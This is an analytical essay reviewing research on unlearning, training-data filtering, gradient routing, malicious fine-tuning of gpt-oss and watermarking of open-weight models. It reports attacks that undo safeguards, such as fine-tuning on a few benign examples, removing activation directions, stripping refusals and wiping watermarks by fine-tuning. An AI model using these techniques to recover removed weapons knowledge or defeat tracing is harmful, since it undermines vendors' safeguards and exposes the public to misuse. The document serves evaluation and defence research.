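RMU did well in its first robustness tests. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak text got an answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned another unlearned model on the computer security texts they had used for unlearning, its score on hazardous questions recovered.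 They had designed RMU for a vendor that keeps the weights and can repeat the unlearning before serving the model, and they wrote that it does not reduce the risk from open-weight models.

### Ten examples of ordinary biology

That fine-tuning test left open whether RMU had erased the knowledge or only hidden it, because the training texts covered the forbidden subject and might have retaught it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ruled out reteaching by fine-tuning the published RMU version of Zephyr on text chosen to exclude the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the RMU model's hazardous biology score from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The RMU model's general exam score changed by less than two percentage points.

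The rise is about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273, far more than ten passages of permitted text could have taught the model. Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated, which is a slight overstatement because they came from a collection meant to preserve general biology. The distinction matters little to a customer, since an agency that fine-tuned an RMU model on harmless biology papers might restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to.

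The researchers also recovered the knowledge without training the model. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models at each layer, worked out the direction in which RMU had shifted them, and removed that direction while the model ran. The score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Refusal-direction ablation uses the same method to remove refusals. In another test, they deleted the 0.9% of weights that seemed most responsible for the unlearning. Deleting weights cannot add facts about biology to a model, yet the score rose to 54.0%.

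The table compares RMU with two alternatives on the same biology questions. One is negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the model less likely to give the hazardous answers. The other is ordinary safety training, which teaches the model to refuse questions on the subject.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Ordinary safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
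| Fine-tuning on 10 permitted examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised opening to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

RMU did worst of the three methods in every attack here, worse even than plain refusal training, the safeguard that unlearning was supposed to improve on. It did better against probes that try to read answers from the model's intermediate layers, which probably explains why the probe results had been so reassuring. NPO held up best, but it lowered the general exam score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 permitted examples restored the hazardous knowledge under all three methods.

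### Recovering facts that nobody supplied

Deeb and Roger designed a test that could distinguish hidden facts from erased ones even when the attacker uses forbidden material. They collected independent facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth.

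Suppose a model has unlearned the years in which a treaty was signed, a bridge opened and a ship sank. Telling it the first two years gives it no clue about the third, so if it had really lost the third, it would still have to guess. If it now gets the third year right, the answer must have come from its own weights.

The argument works only if the facts are independent, so Deeb and Roger tested this. They invented a list of random names and birthdays and gave a model that had never learned them the same retraining on four fifths of the list. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so retraining on some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others. They also removed WMDP questions that shared information, although real science is harder to separate this cleanly.

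They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's score on the fifth group after retraining ÷ original model's score after the same retraining

For the historical dates, the WMDP questions and general exam questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: RMU, training that increases the model's error on the forbidden facts, and training on wrong answers. This rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned model scored 66% after the attack, the rate would be 88%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a rate of 33%. Counting only marks above guessing, the unlearned model would still have recovered 41 points out of 50, or 82%.

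Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model was useless, scoring only 25% on questions about knowledge it was supposed to keep. Retraining still brought back many of the historical dates it had unlearned.

The likely explanation is that unlearning teaches a model to fail on a whole subject, and retraining on part of the subject reverses that general failure. To test whether more selective hiding would last, the researchers taught a model people's birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. This ensured that the hidden birthdays were still in the model. The score on them fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

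However, when the model had learned the invented birthdays through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, which is not far from guessing. RMU still failed. Facts learned late in training may be easier to remove, but a model learns most of its science in its original training. Tests that use invented facts can therefore make an unlearning method look much better than it is.

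The design works for separate facts, but a skill such as programming can't be divided into independent parts, and much of the expertise behind a weapons programme is skill. The design could also miss facts that a future method hid one at a time in different parts of the model. For the methods in use, though, the finding is bad news for a vendor dealing with a state. Even without the particular facts the vendor had removed, a government laboratory might be able to restore them to the model using other facts from the same subject, and it probably has plenty of those.

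### Eight methods and eleven attacks

RMU might be easier to reverse than other unlearning methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, using each to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They saved versions at several stages, which gave them 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives the most successful attack of each kind for four of the methods.

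| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other four methods ended between 64 and 67% after tampering. Fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, which also targets hazardous knowledge, resisted tampering, but its conversation score shows that the model could barely talk.

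Che and colleagues also scored each method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed minus how much it reduced general ability, with 1 as a perfect score. Erasure of Language Memory scored 0.95, but tampering restored all the knowledge it had removed. A vendor that checked only this score, or tested only prompt attacks, would have thought the method nearly ideal.

The researchers recommend tampering as a routine test even for models that never leave the vendor's computers, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and can't be sure they have found the worst one. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. This was still true of 60 models after the UK AI Security Institute contributed its own secret prompt attacks. A vendor that fine-tunes its own model before release can therefore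 get a cautious estimate of what clever users might extract through prompts. If the customer can read the weights, the same test directly measures what the customer could extract by fine-tuning, at least for small models of this family.

Later work has not made this approach hard to reverse. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared many unlearning methods and found that those that disturb activations, as RMU does, generally resist relearning less well than NPO and related methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes new variants of RMU but states that they may not erase anything and that attackers can recover the knowledge.

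NPO has a weakness too, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July. It leaves the weights at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss, so a small change to them is enough to undo the unlearning. Some researchers therefore train the model to settle in a wide, flat basin, where small changes have less effect.

### Copying the outputs into a new model

All of these methods alter weights that already contain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argue that this is the mistake, and that a developer should transfer the unlearned model's behaviour to new weights. They do this through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

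Their first experiment shows why behaviour is a poor guide to what a model contains. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched on both English and Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

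Unlike the studies of RMU, this experiment had a proper baseline for relearning speed. It also suggests why a fresh student resists relearning. The student receives only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. If those outputs no longer contain useful information about Korean, the student has none to learn, and any knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights does not transfer.

The same thing happened when the teacher was a bilingual model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and when the task was to keep addition and subtraction while forgetting multiplication and division. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. RMU produced a worse arithmetic teacher, which solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to keep and still solved 6.8% of those it was meant to forget. Its student also resisted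 relearning less well.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, a method they call UNDO. They set each of the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β scales the noise and α controls how much of the old model to destroy. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student on the teacher's outputs. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer.

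At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as forbidden or permitted, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Two earlier methods designed to withstand relearning, including one based on finding flat basins, deteriorated badly under the same 500-step attack. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates in each attack and counted the most effective one, so the comparison was fairly demanding.

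For a vendor's largest model, 60 to 80% of a training run is a lot of compute to use on one safeguard. But developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and they could add an unlearning step to the teacher first with little extra compute. A vendor might then sell a government the distilled model and keep the teacher, if the government would accept the weaker model.

The evidence is also much thinner for dangerous knowledge than for Korean. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on the WMDP questions with a Gemma model of 2 billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and computer security, but the model's general exam score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability. The researchers blame insufficient training, since they had the resources to distil on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma originally learned from. They expect a large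 developer to do better, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show it.

At best, distillation produces a model equivalent to one that never learned the subject, and such a model can still be taught it. Lee and colleagues' English-only model learned Korean when they trained it on Korean text, though more slowly. If distillation succeeds, the customer can no longer use ten harmless examples or a few known facts to bring back everything else. A state with its own weapons files would have to teach the model the subject properly, which takes much more text and computing. A vendor willing to pay for most of a second training run could instead try to get the same protection by leaving documents on the subject out of the first run.

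## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: Deep Ignorance and gpt-oss

Data filtering means removing documents on a subject before training, so that the model has little hidden knowledge of that subject for a customer to recover. Casper and colleagues think filtering could shape a model's core knowledge from the start, since removing knowledge after training has proved difficult.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and then attacking them. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They targeted the hazardous biology covered by the WMDP test.

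### A word list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. For the first, the researchers had a language model pick out specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous subjects that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. The final list had 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics". A program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.

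The rest could go to a second stage, a small language model the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from everything else. The word list needs a second stage because it is crude. In a test on varied documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions. The "strong filter" dropped every document the word list flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The "weak filter" did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced those documents with ones the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the training data still contained plenty of science.

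Filtering was very cheap. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, so the extra cost was

2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² = 0.83%

That is far less than Lee and colleagues' distillation method, which used most of a training run. However, a developer has to filter before training, so filtering can't be applied to a model that already exists.

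### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers had to fix WMDP's biology test before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% and three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The WMDP scores for RMU and TAR therefore partly measure test-taking skill.

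O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they give the model the four options separately and count the one it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
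| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General exam (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, so they either had some knowledge of the subject or could still eliminate wrong answers. The unfiltered model also had less of this knowledge to begin with than a commercial model. A Llama model of similar size scored 64.6% and 46.3% on the same two tests.

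General ability barely changed, even though the filters removed nearly a tenth of the documents. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test and may be due to chance, since the comparison used only one model of each kind.

Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking, which had done well in earlier tests of tamper resistance. Circuit breaking trains adapters on a finished model. The adapters leave the model's activations on ordinary text unchanged and turn its activations on hazardous text at right angles to the originals, which scrambles the information. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

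### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers on hazardous subjects from the WMDP collection, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models protected only by circuit breaking soon caught up with the unfiltered model. The filtered models learned more slowly and were still behind the unfiltered model when the fine-tuning ended.

This result, the basis for the claim that filtering resists 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, is easy to overinterpret. In EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers explain that every model's score on the hazardous questions rose during the attack, and that the filtered models remained "noticeably worse" than the baseline. The attack therefore removed some of the protection, but not all of it. The paper gives the final scores only as curves on a graph. The researchers ended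 the attack while a gap remained, so the experiment doesn't show how much more training would have closed it.

The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than 0.06% as much text as each model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not very much. They write that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. Even the fairly harmless WMDP collection was expensive to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. EleutherAI hopes the models' resistance will be enough against "data-scarce actors", a group that does not include a government with a biodefence laboratory.

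Filtering held up much better than unlearning when models were fine-tuned on harmless text. Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's effect with ten permitted biology passages. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the scores on hazardous biology didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly failed. The tests aren't quite equivalent, because Wikipedia text is further from hazardous biology than the passages Łucki and colleagues used. But an agency that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own paperwork is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

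The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the final phase of training, expecting it to make the real facts harder to learn. The false biology slowed the attack slightly on the multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the model's score on other tests. They suspect that training on so much biology-like text made the model better at guessing.

### Giving the model the documents

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to draft 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they had only the question, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the abstract.

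A state customer might therefore not need to retrain the model, because it could connect the model to a search tool over its own files. But answering a question about one abstract is much easier than combining hundreds of reports into a workable plan, and a model that lacks the background may fail at the harder task. Nobody tested that here. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a person can find the document with the same search tool, the model may not help much.

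Deep Ignorance combines filtering with circuit breaking mainly because of this gap. Circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever it processes hazardous biology, so the model fails even when the prompt contains the answer. The combination also held up better against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of activations. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed. A customer who can read the weights can therefore remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning. It is more useful on a sealed machine, where the customer can supply documents but can't access the weights.

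### Which bans filtering can serve

Two earlier groups had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such model, with 1.7 billion weights. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered model and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

The researchers hypothesize that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in some way. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove those documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special facts. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

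Filtering could therefore help enforce a ban on work that depends on specialist weapons knowledge, such as designing biological weapons. The evidence comes from biology and medicine, but filtering might also work for chemical and nuclear weapons, since that work draws on a specialist literature too.

Filtering training data can't enforce a ban on mass surveillance, because surveillance needs only the ordinary skill of summarising. Writing propaganda, censoring posts and picking out a vehicle in a description of a street also rely on ordinary skills. To prevent these uses by filtering, a developer would have to remove the data that teaches a model to read and write.

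Computer attacks fall somewhere in between. A developer could leave texts on breaking into systems out of the training data, but customers want a model that writes and debugs software well, and such a model already has much of the skill needed for attacks.

### Larger models and finer filters

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are tiny compared with those that governments buy, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a trend in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by training even smaller models of various sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

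The researchers used a classifier to mark individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents. In the version that worked best, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the marker. A news article that mentions a disease in one paragraph could stay in the training data without that paragraph. For the same increase in error on medical text, this harmed the model's performance on biology less than dropping documents did.

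Rathi and Radford report a "7000× compute slowdown" on medicine for their largest model, meaning that a developer training on unfiltered data could have reached the same error on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30×. Both figures grew with model size. They don't measure how much more compute an attacker needs, because an attacker starts from a model that already understands English and can fine-tune it on medical text alone.

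The fine-tuning results are less dramatic. To bring the largest model back to the unfiltered model's error on medical papers, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on this by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them:

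θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical

Here θ is the weights, ∇L_medical is the gradient of the prediction error on those documents, η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the update. An ordinary step has a minus sign instead. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model then needed to match the unfiltered model's error on such papers.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
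|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But an attacker still needs only about twenty novels' worth of text, up from roughly one novel, or 100,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these budgets small.

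These numbers look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on exam questions, which require particular facts. The exam is closer to what a vendor cares about, but I would not use either number to estimate how much training it would take to restore the missing knowledge in a modern commercial model.

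Neither experiment involved a model anywhere near that size.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has described less encouraging results. Removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what Anthropic's models could do. Removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a broad range of biology and chemistry, and models that can do their own research could fill in gaps anyway. Wei gave no figures, so his account is hard to compare with the published experiments. But a larger model may be better at inferring the missing information from what it has read, and a drug company or public health agency would notice the loss of ordinary biology knowledge.

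The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists filtering among the most durable defences available. It also acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities. A developer would need to know this to filter narrowly.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering leaves the vendor with a model that is no use to a virologist. A vendor with several kinds of customer might prefer to keep the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and delete that part from most copies after training. Gradient routing makes this possible by letting training text on the forbidden subject change only a reserved set of weights.

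*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which are built from many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Hazardous text updates only the router and a set of experts reserved for it. Ordinary text updates only the router and the original experts, with the reserved experts switched off so that the model learns to work without them. A customer who receives a file without the reserved experts can't switch them back on.

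This method's weakness is that it starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. It relies on the original experts losing that knowledge, and it freezes the weights that all experts share, so anything stored there stays. RMU also looked convincing until other researchers attacked it.

A developer can avoid this problem by routing from the start of training, but that can waste a lot of computing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tried to make their knowledge of biology removable. With the original form of gradient routing, the finished model predicted text only about as well as a lightly filtered model that was a fifth of the way through training. The paper's own variant better balanced removing biology with keeping everything else.

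Most of this work has used small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion weights, compared with at most 5 billion before, but it targeted unwanted behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge. As with unlearning, a biodefence agency could ask for the complete model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Because it could not recall them once they were out, OpenAI tried to find out before the release how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one by fine-tuning it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

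They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and in computer attacks, using practice challenges.

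For biology, OpenAI compared the result with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and with a version of its own o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training for computer attacks made little difference. The model could not complete any of the simulated break-ins without hints, mostly because it used its time and tools poorly.

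Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' biological abilities but would not advance them much. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either area, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data. It reused a filter for weapons-related material from an earlier model and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving had helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology. This filtering was much milder than that of O'Brien and colleagues, and a model trained on half of a large collection of text may still learn most of what the collection contains.

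OpenAI chose the comparison models, set the threshold and made the release decision, so the assessment was not independent. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models and so probably underestimated them, which would have made the risk added by gpt-oss look larger. A more serious objection, which they acknowledge, is that if every developer judges its model by how little risk it adds to the last one released, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model.

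The test is also weak evidence of what a state could do. A budget of a few million dollars is small for a defence ministry, and the High threshold concerns help for novices, whereas a weapons laboratory employs experts. The researchers describe their training data as small and incomplete. For example, it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, which an intelligence agency may well have. They also did not put the filtered documents back, although they thought that doing so might make the model more capable. A state with classified research on the subject could train the model on better documents than the ones filtered out.

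Any government that downloads gpt-oss holds a filtered model, and it may hold other filtered models too. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, but EleutherAI complains that none has published how much it removes or what difference that makes. An agency would have to run its own tests to find the gaps in a model's knowledge. It might also object to those gaps, since the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about a vendor that trains a model not to do something the military wants could extend to a vendor that leaves the necessary knowledge out of training.

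## Watermarks and fingerprints when the vendor cannot see the output

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text a model writes. It doesn't restrict what the model does, but it can help someone who later has a document identify which model wrote it. That could help a vendor that can't see what a customer does with its model, as Anthropic couldn't on the Pentagon's classified networks. If a leaked summary of Americans' location records carried Claude's watermark, Anthropic would at least have evidence that Claude had written it.

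### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known kind of text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists look random and change from one token to the next, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them from the text.

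The program then adds a bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance. But if a red token had a 99% chance, as "Obama" may after "Barack", it still has about a 93% chance. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several tokens are plausible.

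To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Somebody who writes without knowing the lists should use about γT green tokens on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that average.

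Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and γ is 0.5. By chance, about 100 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000.

In tests on a small model with 1.3 billion weights, marked texts of 200 tokens had 159.5 green tokens on average, for a z of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, such as passages it had memorised. The mark also withstands a fair amount of editing. If all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, an editor who changes 200 of them can turn at most 400 red, because each change also alters the list for the next token, so z is still at least 6.3.

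Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text to comply with EU transparency rules. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking covers models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026, "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Android Authority quotes the company as saying that its key shows only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The estimate is less reliable for short texts, and the mark is weaker in factual passages.

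### The customer runs the sampler

A model's weights produce probabilities. A separate and much shorter program, the sampler, uses them to pick the token at each step, and the green-list scheme adds its bonus there. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that anyone with the weights can sample from the model's original probabilities. This takes no training and does not make the model less capable. An agency may even do it unintentionally, by loading the weights into its usual software, which has an ordinary sampler with no watermark.

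Most watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID, are applied during sampling. They work for a public API and would also work for a sealed machine, where the vendor supplies both the sampler and the weights and the customer can't open either. If the customer can read the weights, the vendor has to make the weights themselves favour the marked words.

### Three ways to mark the weights

One way is distillation. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher whose sampler added a watermark. The student itself learned to give green tokens higher probability, so its text carries the watermark under any ordinary sampler, and the usual green-token count still detects it.

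Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, skip the training and add a small amount of random noise to the weights of one layer. The vendor keeps a record of the noise, ξ. To test a text y, the detector calculates

ψ = ξ · ∇log p(y) / (σ‖∇log p(y)‖)

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to the text and σ is the typical size of the noise. The gradient, ∇log p(y), shows how to change that layer's weights to make the text more likely. If the text came from the marked model, this change tends to point in the same direction as the noise. If someone wrote the text without any connection to the noise, ψ follows a standard bell curve and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. This holds for text by people and by other models too, so a vendor could tell a court exactly how often the test gives a false alarm. The noise did little harm in Block and colleagues' tests. The largest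 loss they report on school mathematics was from 63.0% to 61.1%, and two of the three models did slightly better with the noise than without it.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that their watermark is "unremovable" under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. Their scheme gives every token in the vocabulary a secret random bonus or penalty, which the model applies at its last layer. The detector adds up the secret numbers for the tokens in a text. When the researchers altered the weights to remove the mark, text quality fell to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

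The proof doesn't cover an attacker who notices how the scheme works. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that no prominent open-weight model has a component of this kind at its last layer, so the customer can spot the vendor's addition and switch it off. The scheme also favours the same tokens in every context, so the customer can work out which ones from the model's text.

### What happens when someone changes the weights

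Gloaguen and colleagues put all three marks into a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then changed it in ways that users of open-weight models commonly do. The table shows the share of 200-token texts that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 5% of unmarked texts, so a detector that flagged texts at random would score 5%.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
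|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Deleting half the weights | 100% | 97% | not tested |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear. Compression and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and they also preserve the watermark, so an agency that compresses a model to fit its hardware would keep the mark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text removes most of the watermark, even though the text doesn't target it and the person training the model doesn't need the key.

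Merging is a smaller worry here because the customer needs another model with compatible weights. The merges in the table used the unmarked original, which a vendor would not hand over. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that helps distilled marks survive merges much better. It simulates a merge at each training step, similar to the way TAR simulates attacks. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average.

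In the same paper, fine-tuning marked models on German or mathematics reduced detection from about 98% to between 15 and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28 and 40% on other kinds of text. (These figures use a stricter threshold, with 1% false alarms.) If an agency fine-tuned a model on its own intelligence reports, the mark would probably fade fastest in new intelligence reports, the texts a vendor enforcing a surveillance ban would most want to recognise.

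Training a model on more watermarked text makes the mark somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list mark into the small 2019 model GPT-2, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was between 81 and 91%, compared with 48% for the standard method. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, it was around 60%, compared with 47%. A vendor trains its own models and could build the mark in from the beginning, but nobody has published a test of this on a large model.

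### Newer marks

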